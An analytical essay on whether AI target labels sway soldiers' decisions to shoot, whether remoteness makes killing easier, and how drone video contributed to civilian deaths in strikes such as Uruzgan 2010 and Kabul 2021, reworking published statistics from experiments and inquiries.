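The first 54 participants watched clear footage in August 2024. When the labels made no difference, the researchers suspected that people could see the weapons too well to need the labels. In September they darkened and blurred the clips and showed them to another 27 trainees. Participants made the correct decision 77.6% of the time with clear footage and 69.4% with blurred footage. The blur may not account for the whole drop, because the second group included more second-year students and fewer people who had taken the course in military ethics.

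The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. What the person was carrying mattered far more, particularly in the series with the camera.

### The camera that looked like a weapon

The researchers analysed the decisions with a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a clip changes the log-odds of a correct decision (the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). For the clear clips in the first series, the intercept was 0.84 and the coefficient for the object was −1.72. They coded the rifle as −1 and the camera as +1. Leaving clothing and labels at their average, the model is

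log-odds of a correct decision = 0.84 − 1.72 × *object*.

The rest is arithmetic from those published coefficients:

- With a rifle, the log-odds are 0.84 + 1.72 = 2.56, and the probability of a correct decision is 1 / (1 + e^−2.56), or about 93%.
- With a camera, the log-odds are 0.84 − 1.72 = −0.88, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^0.88), or about 29%.

The share of correct decisions in that series supports this reading of the coding. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that 61.1% were correct, and the two probabilities average 61%. If the rifle were coded as 0 and the camera as 1, the average would be about 50%. The researchers' own calculation, for a person in military clothing with an incorrect label, gives similar figures of 93.7% for the rifle and 32.1% for the camera.

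Shooting was the only wrong decision about someone with a camera, so the error rate for those clips is also the rate at which the trainee officers shot. With clear footage and about 20 seconds to watch, they shot the person with the camera roughly 70% of the time. The same calculation for the blurred clips gives about 82% correct decisions when the person held a rifle and 14% when the person held a camera, so they shot the person with the camera about 86% of the time.

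Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attribute this to the camera's unusual shape, which they chose because soldiers and software both meet unfamiliar objects in war. In the other series, where the choice was between a gun and an ordinary phone, about 94% of decisions were correct when the footage was clear.

These results don't fit the researchers' description of the scenes as straightforward, or their suggestion that participants hesitated to pull the trigger. They base that suggestion on two percentages from the clear round, which they describe as 96.1% correct decisions when holding fire was right and 68.9% when shooting was right. If half the clips called for each response, those figures would average 82.5%, well above the overall rate of 77.6%. The figures match the overall rate if 96.1% is the share of decisions to hold fire that were correct, and 68.9% is the share of decisions to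 shoot that were correct. On that reading, participants were too ready to fire. They shot in about 68% of clips although only half showed a weapon, and three in ten of their shots were at someone unarmed.

Participants were also overwhelmingly confident, even when they were wrong, so their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage. The researchers suggest that participants may have ignored the labels because they felt sure of what they saw.

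### Why the labels made no measurable difference

One possible reason is that the briefing told participants the labels could be wrong. Many said they stopped trusting the system once they noticed a mistake. Dobos and colleagues think the warning may have led some people to disregard the labels altogether. They also suggest that people generally prefer to rely on their own eyes than on information from an unfamiliar machine.

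Half of the labels were wrong, so they gave no information about whether someone was armed, and participants who ignored them were well calibrated. The experiment therefore can't show that soldiers would also ignore software that is right nine times in ten. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues propose setting accuracy at 80% in future studies.

The lack of time pressure may also have mattered. Some participants found the clips too slow and felt no urgency, so they had little reason to take a shortcut.

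A null result from 81 people also does not rule out a real effect. In the clear round, participants were correct 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with incorrect ones. The report attributes these figures to the first series, but their average matches the rate for both series combined, so they almost certainly cover all the clips. The gap between correct and incorrect labels is 2.7 points, with a margin of error of roughly eight points if every decision is treated as independent. Correct labels might therefore have lowered accuracy by as much as five points or raised it by almost eleven, compared with incorrect ones.

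The results from the blurred round are even less certain. Participants did best with incorrect labels (72.2%), then with correct labels (69.4%), and worst with no labels (66.7%). There were about 108 decisions in each condition, so each condition differs from the next by three decisions. The gap between correct and incorrect labels has a margin of error of about 12 points.

In the blurred camera-and-rifle clips, the coefficient for having no label came close to the usual threshold for significance (−0.55, with a standard error of 0.31). The researchers calculated that removing an incorrect label would cut correct decisions about a person with a rifle from 87% to 70%. It would be odd for a wrong label to help so much, so this may well be chance. But a study that can't distinguish a 17-point change from chance is too small to rule out effects that would matter in combat. The researchers counted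 clothing as significant in the clear clips, although its estimate (−0.27, with a standard error of 0.15) was barely further from zero relative to its error.

The published models also don't show separately whether correct labels helped when the object was a camera. Participants needed the most help with the camera, since they were nearly always right about the rifle. An average across both objects could hide a benefit.

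After viewing clear clips with correct labels, 51.8% of participants said the labels had not affected their decision. More people reported an effect when the footage was blurred, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that they relied on the labels somewhat more. Participants' decisions don't show this pattern, since accuracy with blurred footage was slightly higher when the labels were wrong than when they were correct. The researchers' pilot study had suggested that labels influence moral decisions, but the larger experiment did not confirm it.

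The data don't fully support the claim that some ethical concern about this software is "premature". The experiment shows that a label on a screen doesn't automatically override what a soldier thinks he sees, but it also shows that a person who watches the video and makes the final decision may still shoot someone holding a camera.

### Comparing the experiments

The table sets these two studies beside the experiments on identification.

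| Study | Participants | Task | Time pressure | Own view of the evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults in nine countries | Identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile | 10 seconds in easier rounds, 7 in harder ones | Yes, but with one feature out of sight in harder rounds | Changed their answer in 23% of rounds with advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 West Point cadets, compared with 702 young civilians | Same aircraft task | Same | Same | Followed wrong AI advice in an estimated 8.3% of easier rounds, against 18.2% for civilians |
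| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online | Identify enemies or civilians and decide whether to fire a missile | Each image visible for about two-thirds of a second | Only a memory of the image's symbol | Changed their identification in 58.3% and 67.3% of disagreements with a robot |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve or refuse a simulated strike | None mentioned in the abstract | Intelligence from an officer or the software, with more detail in the second experiment | Approved fewer strikes from software, until they had more detail |
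| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Shoot or hold fire | Clips of about 20 seconds, which some found slow | Yes, on video | No significant effect of correct or incorrect labels |

Some of the disagreement between the studies disappears when their outcomes are put on a common scale. For studies that scored answers as right or wrong, the scale can be accuracy with correct advice minus accuracy with wrong advice. People who ignored the advice would score 0, and people who always followed it would score 100. Holbrook's participants score about 58 in the first experiment and 67 in the second. The West Point cadets score roughly 19, based on the estimates of how often they switched. The Australians score about 3 with clear footage and −3 with blurred footage. The Australian study therefore rules out anything like the deference that Holbrook found, though it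 can't prove that labels had no effect.

The Israeli study can't be placed on that scale because it compared sources of advice. Its result is compatible with those of Holbrook's experiments, which had no human adviser. For example, a person who gave way to a robot in 60% of disagreements and to a human officer in 70% would show both heavy reliance on a machine and a preference for people.

Whether people could check the advice is still the most plausible explanation for the differences among the other studies. The Australians could, since they had about 20 seconds to watch the person. But people can look and still misjudge what they see, as with the camera, and participants did not clearly rely on the labels when the clips were blurred.

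The two studies also differed in what participants knew about the adviser's accuracy. Holbrook's participants never found out when the robot was wrong, whereas the Australians saw labels that plainly contradicted the picture. This could explain much of the difference in results, even if both groups were equally inclined to trust machines.

Unlike people asked to identify an aircraft, the Israeli participants could refuse. Refusing a strike in a simulation looks safe because no enemy rocket lands on anyone afterwards. That may make participants less likely to approve strikes recommended by any source and magnify small doubts about the software, particularly when civilians are nearby. Holbrook's participants likewise resisted the robot more when it favoured killing. The Australian gunners, by contrast, had colleagues to protect, so holding fire felt dangerous, and they shot too often.

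Cadets and trainee officers deferred to the AI least, but this may not be because military personnel are more sceptical of AI than civilians. Only the West Point study gave military and civilian participants the same task, and it could not establish why they differed. The Australians had better evidence than Holbrook's civilians, so the video may explain their independence better than military training does.

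## Whether distance makes people readier to kill

The Australian trainees played gunners 500 metres from a checkpoint, and they shot unarmed people too often. The study didn't give the same task to gunners at the checkpoint, so it can't show whether distance contributed to those errors. Testing that would require keeping the target and the orders the same and changing only where the shooter is. This is hard to do when the targets are people, and the best-known attempt used insects.

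### The ladybug experiments

In 2017 Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, and his colleagues asked 317 undergraduates to test a machine that supposedly killed ladybugs. The machine was a convincing fake, and no ladybugs died. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, an assistant first showed each student the machine apparently grinding up an insect. The student then received ten ladybugs in clear capsules, with instructions to kill at least two and as many more as they liked.

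Some students sat two feet from the machine. Others operated it from another room, where they saw and heard it over a video link. The researchers told half of the remote students that the machine was in the same building, and the other half that it was in a laboratory across the country. Remote students killed more ladybugs than students beside the machine. Those who thought the machine was across the country did not kill significantly more than those who thought it was in the same building.

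The comparison between the two remote groups is more relevant to drones than the main result. Students in another room were farther from the insects and also saw them on a screen, so either change could explain why they killed more. The two remote groups had the same screen and differed only in how far away they thought the insects were, which had no measurable effect on how many they killed. Rutchick and colleagues concluded that psychological remoteness matters more than physical distance. If they are right, a jet pilot who sees a target only on a cockpit display may feel much of the same effect as a drone pilot in Nevada.

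Pacific Standard reports the direction of the main result but not its size. Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and gave full figures in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*. They analysed data from 205 students, mostly women, with an average age of about 19. Rutchick co-wrote the paper, so this was not an independent replication. In the table, *d* is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Psychologists usually call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

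| | Same room | Remote | *d* | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladybugs killed beyond the required two | 4.37 | 4.96 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Negative emotion (nine-point scale) | 5.91 | 5.06 | 0.42 | 0.003 |
| Feeling of distance (nine-point scale) | 4.17 | 5.12 | 0.59 | < 0.001 |

Remote students killed about 0.6 more ladybugs on average, with a margin of error from roughly 0.3 fewer to 1.5 more, so the difference may be due to chance. But the researchers planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.4, and reliably detecting one of 0.18 would take nearly 1,000 students. The replication therefore neither confirms nor refutes the original finding.

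Remote students did feel significantly less bad about the killing. In 2017 the significant difference had been in killing, not in negative emotion. Katz and colleagues point out that both effects ran in the same direction in both studies, and they suggest that people kill more when it upsets them less. In their statistical model, the difference in negative emotion accounts for 0.61 ladybugs, the whole gap between the groups. However, the researchers acknowledge that the order of events is unclear, because the students rated their feelings only after they had finished. Someone who was upset may have stopped early, or someone who had killed all ten may have decided afterwards that it hadn't been so bad.

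### From students to crews under orders

In its press release *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), CSUN said that distance makes people readier to kill in general. Katz and colleagues are more careful, and warn that killing insects in a usability test may not involve the same psychology as killing in war.

Apart from the victims, the largest difference between the students and a drone crew is in what they decide. The students chose how many ladybugs to kill, and it didn't matter which ones. A drone crew has a particular target, a commander's approval and rules of engagement. The crew can still decide how sure they need to be before they fire, whether to ask for another look and whether to object, but the ladybug task measured none of these decisions. The students were closer to the position of a commander who may lawfully attack many targets and need not attack any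 of them.

The students who sat next to the machine were also safe, which makes the experiment cleaner because it separates closeness from fear. In combat the two usually occur together. Even if the ladybug effect is real and applies to killing people, fear could make a soldier near the enemy readier to fire than a crew on another continent.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s better resemble the situation of people under orders. An authority figure told participants to inflict pain on another person as a punishment. *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* (Petras, ten Oever and Jansma, 2016) reports that participants obeyed less when the victim was physically closer. This is better evidence than the ladybug research that distance can weaken resistance to an order to hurt someone. But Milgram's victim was not an enemy fighter and threatened no one, so participants had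 a strong moral reason to refuse, which a crew ordered to attack a lawful target may not have.

### Shooting at human figures

Petras and her colleagues at Maastricht University tested the effect of distance using human-like targets in a video game. Their 30 volunteers watched a virtual desert in which a soldier or a civilian appeared for one second at a time. Half had to shoot the soldiers and spare the civilians, while the other half only had to spot the soldiers. In some rounds the figure stood about two metres away at eye level, and in others the volunteers looked down on it from farther away.

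The view made no significant difference to what people did. Those shooting took an average of 546 milliseconds to respond at close range and 552 from above, and all volunteers made errors in fewer than 4% of rounds.

Recordings of electrical activity in the brain did differ, suggesting less attention and arousal in the overhead view among the volunteers who were shooting, but not among those who were spotting. Petras and colleagues interpret this as weaker moral engagement. A simpler explanation is that only the shooters heard a gunshot and watched the target fall, and a figure that collapses two metres away is more startling than one seen from above. The signal that the researchers had originally chosen to measure inner conflict was stronger at close range among both shooters and spotters, so it does not support the idea that distance eased a moral conflict about killing.

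The game also couldn't show whether distance made people readier to kill, because the instructions settled whom to shoot. It measured speed and accuracy. Readiness to fire is a separate matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose two crews each watch 100 people, 50 of them armed:

| | Armed people shot | Unarmed people shot | Correct decisions | Total shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First crew | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 80 | 60 |
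| Second crew | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 80 | 40 |

The crews are equally accurate, but the first is much readier to fire and kills three times as many unarmed people. If distance made the second crew behave like the first, a study that counted only correct decisions would find no effect. An experiment on readiness to kill has to leave the shooter some doubt about the target and some freedom to hold fire, and it has to count each kind of mistake separately.

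### Who the interviewers spoke to

The other main evidence comes from the crews themselves. In *Distance in War*, Lieutenant Colonel Joseph Campo reports on interviews with American crews of the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper. He had flown both drones and the F-16 fighter. For the full study, he interviewed 111 pilots and sensor operators (the crew members who control the camera and guide the missile) from 13 squadrons across the United States. He included only people who had killed with a drone. He asked about their emotional, social and cognitive responses to their first kill, how mentally engaged they felt in combat and how much they played video games.

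This sample suits a study of how people react to killing, but it is poor for measuring reluctance to kill because it excludes anyone who refused from the start or left before a first strike. The interviewees also described their feelings and conduct to an officer of their own service.

Peter Lee's *The Distance Paradox* draws on 90 interviews with members of Britain's Reaper community between July 2016 and February 2018. His interviewees included former crew members, spouses and partners. Lee, an academic at the University of Portsmouth, also had permission to watch the Royal Air Force's two Reaper squadrons at work, including during a lethal strike. He mainly wanted to know why some people can do the job for years while others are exhausted after two, so he didn't set out to test whether distance makes killing easier.

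Jeangène Vilmer relied on his contact with French crews since 2013 and on interviews in 2020, including those at Cognac air base on 7 July with the pilots, sensor operator and image operator he quotes. France had begun drone strikes only in December 2019, so the crews had about seven months' experience of firing from their own aircraft. When he asked crews whether they felt they were fighting a remote war, they said no, because they deployed to the theatre. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about killing from another continent.

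### What the crews felt

Nearly three-quarters of Campo's interviewees reported an emotional response to their first kill, and about a third reported a negative one. Almost a quarter had both positive and negative feelings about the same strike, typically satisfaction at having helped troops on the ground and regret at having taken a life. When Campo also counted social and cognitive effects, 94% had responded in some way. All the interviewees rejected the comparison with a video game, but few people would accept it if an interviewer asked them directly.

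Lee's observations depend less on what people are willing to admit. He sat behind a sensor operator guiding a missile towards an Islamic State fighter on a motorbike. The operator held his breath for the half-minute of the missile's flight, then exclaimed that his heart was "beating out of my chest". Almost all the crew members Lee interviewed described surges of adrenaline around a strike. One of the exceptions, a very experienced crew member, said he felt "absolutely cold" and that his heart rate barely moved.

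Together these accounts refute the claim that drone crews generally feel nothing, but crews may still feel less than they would at close range, the effect Katz and colleagues found with ladybugs. Campo accepts that distance may weaken the reaction. He adds that without comparable data on other combatants, nobody can say whether drone crews are more or less engaged than snipers or pilots in cockpits.

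### Seeing the target closely

Lee calls his argument the distance paradox. Reaper crews are farther from their targets than any aircrew before them, but at maximum resolution the camera gives them a view comparable to that of a First World War pilot about 100 yards from an enemy aircraft. They also watch the aftermath of their strikes. One pilot told Lee about watching a man for weeks as he played with his children, and then watching the family when someone brought them his body.

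Campo found that high-definition video made no difference to crews' psychological responses, and that crews who had tracked a target for an extended period responded much like those who had not. If visual closeness made killing harder, sharper pictures and longer surveillance should both have produced stronger reactions. The findings therefore count against the argument that long surveillance brings crews closer to their targets. They are not conclusive, because nobody assigned crews to long or short surveillance at random, and Campo measured feelings after a strike rather than hesitation before it.

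Crews can also control how much they see. A French image operator told Jeangène Vilmer, "When it is too difficult, we zoom out to protect ourselves." A French sensor operator said that arming the Reaper had made things a little easier, because the flash and smoke of a bomb fill the picture. Before that, crews had watched helicopters fire bullets at people and seen more disturbing things. How much a crew sees therefore varies from strike to strike, even at the same distance.

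In Campo's study, crews reacted most strongly when friendly ground troops were in danger, although they had never met the soldiers. The French crews likewise said that hearing troops over the radio made them feel closer to those troops.

This kind of engagement could make a crew readier to fire. One of Lee's interviewees, whom he calls Ross, said the strikes that troubled people were the ones that didn't happen, because the crew had to leave a threat in place. A strike might not happen because civilians were nearby, for example. Another interviewee, Ken, who had left the Reaper force, said he missed the thrill of a successful attack. When he sees police helicopter footage on television, his heart rate rises and he starts to plan how he would strike the person or vehicle on the screen. Ken is not indifferent, but nothing in his account suggests reluctance to strike. Whether emotional attachment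 restrains a crew depends on whom they are attached to, which critics and defenders of drones often overlook when they argue about whether crews are detached.

### Post-traumatic stress

Defenders of drone crews also cite their mental health as evidence that they are not detached. Campo cites a survey of 1,084 drone operators, published in 2014 by the US Air Force psychologist Wayne Chappelle and three colleagues, in which 4.3% had at least moderately severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Petras and colleagues contrast a rate of about 4% with estimates of 12–17% for veterans of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan. But Jeangène Vilmer cites studies in which drone pilots had mental health problems about as often as pilots of crewed aircraft.

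Both comparisons can be correct, because the groups are different. Infantry soldiers risk their own lives and see friends die, so their higher rate doesn't show that killing at close range is the cause. Katz and colleagues see support for their theory in the diagnostic rules for PTSD, which generally exclude events seen only through electronic media. But the rules make an exception for people who see such events as part of their work, as drone crews do.

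The survey shows that the work seriously affects some operators, but not that killing is the cause, since it covered operators in general and crews also witness atrocities they can't prevent. A British sensor operator told Lee that he had watched a prisoner being beheaded 18 hours after coming home from a school trip. Exhaustion is an even less reliable sign of engagement with killing. An earlier Air Force study found it in 14–26% of drone crews and attributed it mainly to shift work and long hours.

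Distress after a strike also doesn't prove that a crew used good judgement before it. Campo found that crews in squadrons that didn't usually socialise after missions were more than three times as likely to report negative emotions about their first strike, but socialising after a mission can't change a decision the crew has already made. Former fighter and bomber pilots reported negative emotions about their first drone kill in 10% of cases, compared with 44% for pilots who had flown transport or reconnaissance aircraft. Campo describes the differences between backgrounds as not statistically significant, and even if they were, they wouldn't show that the former fighter and bomber pilots chose their targets less carefully.

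### Holding fire

Crews' actions before a strike are more relevant here than their feelings afterwards. About 4% of Campo's interviewees (four or five people) had taken steps to avoid killing. Half told their leaders, and the others hid it. Lee met two people who could no longer kill, even when the target was a positively identified enemy and the strike was lawful. One of them, Jake, had been in a crew that could hit only one of two men, and he asked what right he had to decide which of them would live. Distance had not removed these people's resistance to killing, but they are a small minority in both studies.

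When Campo asked whether crews had ever come close to firing and then not done so, a larger group (22 people, about a fifth of the sample) described stopping a strike and, they thought, preventing unintended casualties. In each story the crew had orders to strike, but something "did not feel right" about the target or its surroundings. They looked again, and then recommended or demanded a different course. The ladybug experiments left out this kind of discretion, which some crews use even under orders.

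But the 22 stories are the crews' own accounts of harm that never happened. They also don't show how often such doubts stop a strike, because nobody counted the strikes in which a crew had similar doubts and fired anyway. According to Lee's article, a pilot might release a weapon only about once for every five or six times they begin to seek authorisation, depending on the circumstances. That figure doesn't measure the crews' reluctance either, since the rules of engagement and the presence of civilians prevent many of those strikes.

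Neither study has equivalent figures for pilots in cockpits. Those pilots might hold back just as often, or less often because their few minutes over the target leave no time for a second look. In the second case, the drone crews' restraint would owe more to how long a Reaper can stay in the air than to the crews' feelings about the person on the screen.

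## Whether distance makes mistakes more likely and harder to catch

A crew that hesitates to kill can still kill the wrong people if it misunderstands what is on the screen. Remote viewing can cause misunderstandings in several ways, but only some of them depend on how far away the crew is, since pilots overhead often rely on a screen too.

### What the picture leaves out

A camera can show a wide area or fine detail, but not both at once. Suppose a video image is 1,280 pixels wide. If each pixel covers 5 centimetres of ground, enough to show the outline of a person, the image covers 64 metres. If the operator zooms out to show a kilometre, each pixel covers about 78 centimetres, and a person seen from above takes up no more than one pixel. An operator who zooms in to study a suspect therefore can't see people approaching from outside the image.

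Distance may have mattered in Gaza on 16 July 2014, when Israeli missiles killed four boys of the Bakr family, aged 10 and 11. *Above the law* (Krebs, 2023) reconstructs the attack from the Israeli state's reply to a court petition. Intelligence had warned that Hamas fighters would gather at a compound in the harbour. Drone operators saw three or four figures run into it and identified them as Hamas operatives. The first missile killed one boy, and the second killed three more as they fled along the public beach. The strikes also injured four other children, although the forces had seen nobody except the figures they attacked. Krebs suggests that the forces had zoomed in too closely to notice the others.

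The operators also mistook the boys for adults. The Attorney General's office later accepted that they were easy to recognise as children from the ground, as journalists' photographs showed, but it judged the decision by what was visible in the aerial video. A military expert who reviewed that video said it was very hard to tell that the figures were children.

The Gaza case is a rare comparison of two views of the same people at the same time, and the view from the ground was clearly better. But it is little evidence of how physical distance affects judgement. Israeli crews fly drones over Gaza from inside Israel, so these operators were probably only tens of kilometres away. A jet pilot with a similar camera might well have made the same mistake.

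Poor resolution played a larger part in an earlier case that Krebs describes. In January 2009, Israeli commanders watching grainy drone images thought five men carrying firewood were fighters with rocket-propelled grenades. The resulting attack on a house killed 21 members of the al-Samouni family. Israeli soldiers had ordered the family into the house the day before, so the army already had the local knowledge that could have corrected the mistake, but it apparently didn't affect the commanders' decision.

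Other gaps come from the type of sensor. Infrared shows body heat at night but loses colour, so it can hide the red cross on a medical building. Video often comes without sound, so an operator may see people run without hearing what they are shouting.

Signal delay is another possible cause. A comment on the politics blog Duck of Minerva (2014) lists it among the handicaps of drones, along with degraded imagery and a view like looking through a "soda straw", but gives no figures. If the picture arrives two seconds late, someone walking at 1.5 metres per second has moved three metres, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour has moved about 28. The missile's flight time usually matters more. The missile Lee watched took half a minute, long enough for a child to come out of a house and reach the target. A crewed aircraft firing the same missile from the same range would have that problem too.

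### Tired crews and dull watches

A drone can stay in the air much longer than a person can concentrate. *Psychological Dimensions of Drone Warfare* (Hijazi, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) reviews US Air Force surveys in which nearly half of the drone operators said they were stressed to extremely stressed. Most blamed the boredom of monitoring large amounts of video and audio, as well as long hours and shift work. The surveys didn't count mistakes, so they can't show that tired crews misidentify more people.

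Mary Cummings, who proposed the moral buffer, studied boredom more directly in a 2013 experiment. She and three colleagues asked people to supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, participants were distracted for almost half the time. But the second-best performer scored only 1% below the best despite being distracted for nearly a third of the session, because he looked back at the screen often enough to help when the automation needed input.

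Distraction doesn't always ruin performance, at least when the work consists of occasional interventions. A crew watching a courtyard has a harder problem, because a child may be visible for only three seconds and the crew gets no signal to look. Pilots who spend a few minutes over a target have less time to get bored, but also less time to see the child.

### When video crowds out other information

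People may also give video too much weight compared with what they hear or read. Krebs describes a 2009 experiment by John McGuirl, Nadine Sarter and David Woods in which participants under pressure directed the response to a simulated incident. They trusted continuous aerial imagery more than spoken and written messages, and paid more attention to it. Nearly all of them missed important changes that other sources reported but the images didn't show.

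In a 2017 field experiment by Tal Oron-Gilad and Yisrael Parmet, some participants on a simulated patrol had a video feed from a robot vehicle a few dozen metres ahead. They were slower to get their bearings and respond to threats than participants without the feed, and reported a heavier workload. The feed caused these problems even though the participants were almost at the scene.

Krebs reports the direction of these effects but not their size. If they also occur in targeting, remote crews are at a particular disadvantage. Much of the information that could correct their interpretation of the video, such as a report from nearby troops, reaches them as speech or text, and McGuirl's participants neglected both speech and text.

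### Uruzgan, February 2010

A US strike in southern Afghanistan shows how a doubt can disappear between people watching the same scene. According to *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), a post on the geographer Derek Gregory's blog Geographical Imaginations, three Chinook helicopters and an escorting AC-130 gunship took off from a remote base in Uruzgan province before dawn on 21 February 2010. They were supporting American special forces, who soon faced militants near the village of Khod. Three civilian vehicles carrying more than 30 people were also on the roads that morning.

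Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* recounts that at 5.31 the gunship's commander warned it was at the limit of its fuel and could stay for at most five minutes unless it had orders to fire. A Predator drone flown by a crew in Nevada kept following the vehicles.

*Rethinking the Drone War* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2016) identifies two mistakes by the Predator crew. The crew mistook the movements of the first two vehicles for those of Taliban fighters preparing to attack. When a third vehicle joined them, the crew treated it as hostile too, which Lewis and Vavrichek call "guilt by association".

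The released transcript of the crew's conversation shows that image analysts in Florida, who were watching the same video, reported children near the vehicles. The crew was sceptical and complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. The ground team heard that there were children, but when it asked about their ages, the crew weakened the report by describing them as adolescents.

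Headquarters staff were also planning to use helicopters to stop the vehicles and find out who was inside, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, and a military lawyer who joined late was monitoring the video. Before staff could stop the vehicles, two attack helicopters fired on them. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured, while Gregory puts the deaths at between 15 and 21.

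Major General Timothy McHale, who led the inquiry, found that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) correctly places blame on both the crew and the command posts. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* also describes failures at two command posts in Afghanistan. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan, those posts never gave the ground commander the evidence and analysis showing that the vehicles were not a threat. The commander waited several hours before the strike but still didn't clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or which way they were heading.

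The helicopter crews were closer to the vehicles than anyone else involved in the strike, but they still fired. Being close didn't give them a reason to question the identification that others had passed to them.

Relaying reports through several people can distort a commander's picture of events even if nobody lies. Suppose, for illustration, that each report passes through three people before it reaches the commander. Each person passes on 95% of reports of hostile behaviour but only 70% of reports of harmless behaviour, because those seem less urgent. The commander then receives about 86% of the first kind (0.95³) and 34% of the second (0.70³). Adding analysts to such a chain helps only if the doubts they raise reach the commander.

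### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike on a white Toyota Corolla in a Kabul courtyard killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. US Central Command completed an inquiry within two weeks, but the public saw none of it until January 2023, when a lawsuit by the New York Times led to the release of 66 partly redacted pages. Krebs bases her account largely on these pages.

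Three days before the strike, an attack on Kabul airport had killed many people. Intelligence then warned that the Islamic State's Afghan branch would attack US forces there with a white Corolla and a motorcycle. On the morning of the strike, a drone detected a white Corolla heading for a compound that analysts associated with the group. Several drones followed the car for about eight hours, including one that the CIA operated. Analysts fitted what they saw into the plot they expected:

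| What the video showed | How analysts interpreted it |
|---|---|
| The car stopped around the city, picking up and dropping off men | Evasive driving, typical of the group before an attack |
| Men carefully loaded bags and boxes | Explosives |
| A motorcycle appeared nearby | A match with the warning |
| Someone shut a gate behind the parked car, and a person approached it | A staging site and another member of the plot |

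After commanders had approved the strike, a report arrived that the target would postpone the attack until the next day. That removed the reason to hurry, but the people involved didn't want to lose sight of the car and went ahead. Trees and an overhang hid part of the courtyard. One analyst eventually saw more movement from the house but "did not have time to react".

Central Command attributed the misidentification to confirmation bias. A later Air Force review blamed "execution errors" combined with the same bias, and found no violation of law.

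Long observation can make this bias worse. Suppose the chance that the car held a bomb was 5% at the start, or odds of 1 to 19, and that an ordinary driver was just as likely as an attacker to produce each of the four sights in the table. The sights would not help tell the two apart, so the chance should stay at 5%. But an analyst who expects an attack might treat each sight as four times more likely to come from an attacker. The analyst would then multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 and get 256 to 19, a chance of 93%.

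The numbers are invented, but the point applies generally. An analyst who watches more video sees more ambiguous things, and one who reads each of them as slightly suspicious becomes more certain without learning anything. A second analyst who has watched the same video and heard the same warning isn't an independent check.

The Kabul strike is evidence against the idea that watching someone for a long time reliably corrects a false suspicion. It also weakens the argument that safety gives remote crews time to think. The analysts weren't in danger from the car, but they believed troops at the airport were. One said that "the risk of failure to prevent an imminent attack weighed heavily".

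Krebs chose four cases, including Gaza and Kabul, because aerial video had contributed to a known disaster in each. She acknowledges that these cases can't show how often video leads people to the right decision.

### Mistakes that stay hidden

A force that misidentifies civilians before a strike may count them as dead fighters afterwards. US officials initially called the Kabul strike "righteous" and changed their account only after journalists investigated. Without reporters and relatives at the scene, the official record might still describe a successful attack on a car bomb.

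Lewis and Vavrichek describe an older example from Deh Bala in eastern Afghanistan, where American airstrikes in July 2008 hit a group of people walking to a wedding. A military spokesman immediately denied that any civilians had died. Local people then found and identified the bodies, and a US inquiry confirmed dozens of casualties.

In Afghanistan, American forces responded to such cases by sending troops to inspect strike sites when they could. Lewis and Vavrichek report that these inspections were far less likely to miss civilian harm than assessments from the air. In Pakistan, the United States had few people who could inspect strike sites. John Brennan, then a White House adviser, said in June 2011 that there had been no collateral deaths there in about ten months. Pakistan's government told a UN investigator that drone strikes had killed at least 400 civilians and probably 200 more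 in roughly the decade to 2013. The two claims cover different periods, but Lewis and Vavrichek think it likely that the US government didn't know the true scale of the harm.

Errors are hard to catch in places where the attacking force has nobody on the ground, and moving the drone crew closer wouldn't help. But remote weapons do make it easier for a state to strike in those places.

### Larry Lewis's comparison

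The best-known statistic on drones and mistakes comes from Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a research organisation with close ties to the US military. Using classified data on air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011, he reported that drone strikes were "an order of magnitude more likely to result in civilian casualties per engagement" than strikes by crewed aircraft. The number of casualties per incident was about the same. The quotation is from the opening paragraph of his executive summary, which is public and reproduced in Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013).

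Lewis later explained the terms to Gregory. An engagement is any use of force against a target, and an incident is an engagement that harms civilians. The average harm per strike is therefore

casualties per engagement = (incidents per engagement) × (casualties per incident).

Drone strikes were about ten times as likely as strikes by crewed aircraft to harm civilians, but when a strike did harm civilians, the number harmed was about the same for both.

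The tenfold difference is in how often an engagement harmed civilians, not in total casualties, though a reader of Popular Science's *What's next for the drone war?* might conclude the latter. Gregory estimates that drones made only 5–6% of weapon releases in Afghanistan in that period, so they could have caused fewer casualties overall. Suppose crewed aircraft carried out 1,000 engagements and 1% harmed civilians, while drones carried out 60 and 10% did. At three casualties per incident, crewed aircraft would have caused 30 casualties and drones 18.

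The example also shows how uncertain the ratio could be. Lewis's counts are classified, but if drones had caused only six incidents, chance alone could plausibly have produced anything from two to 13 with the same underlying risk. The true ratio could then be anywhere from four to 22, before allowing for uncertainty about the crewed aircraft.

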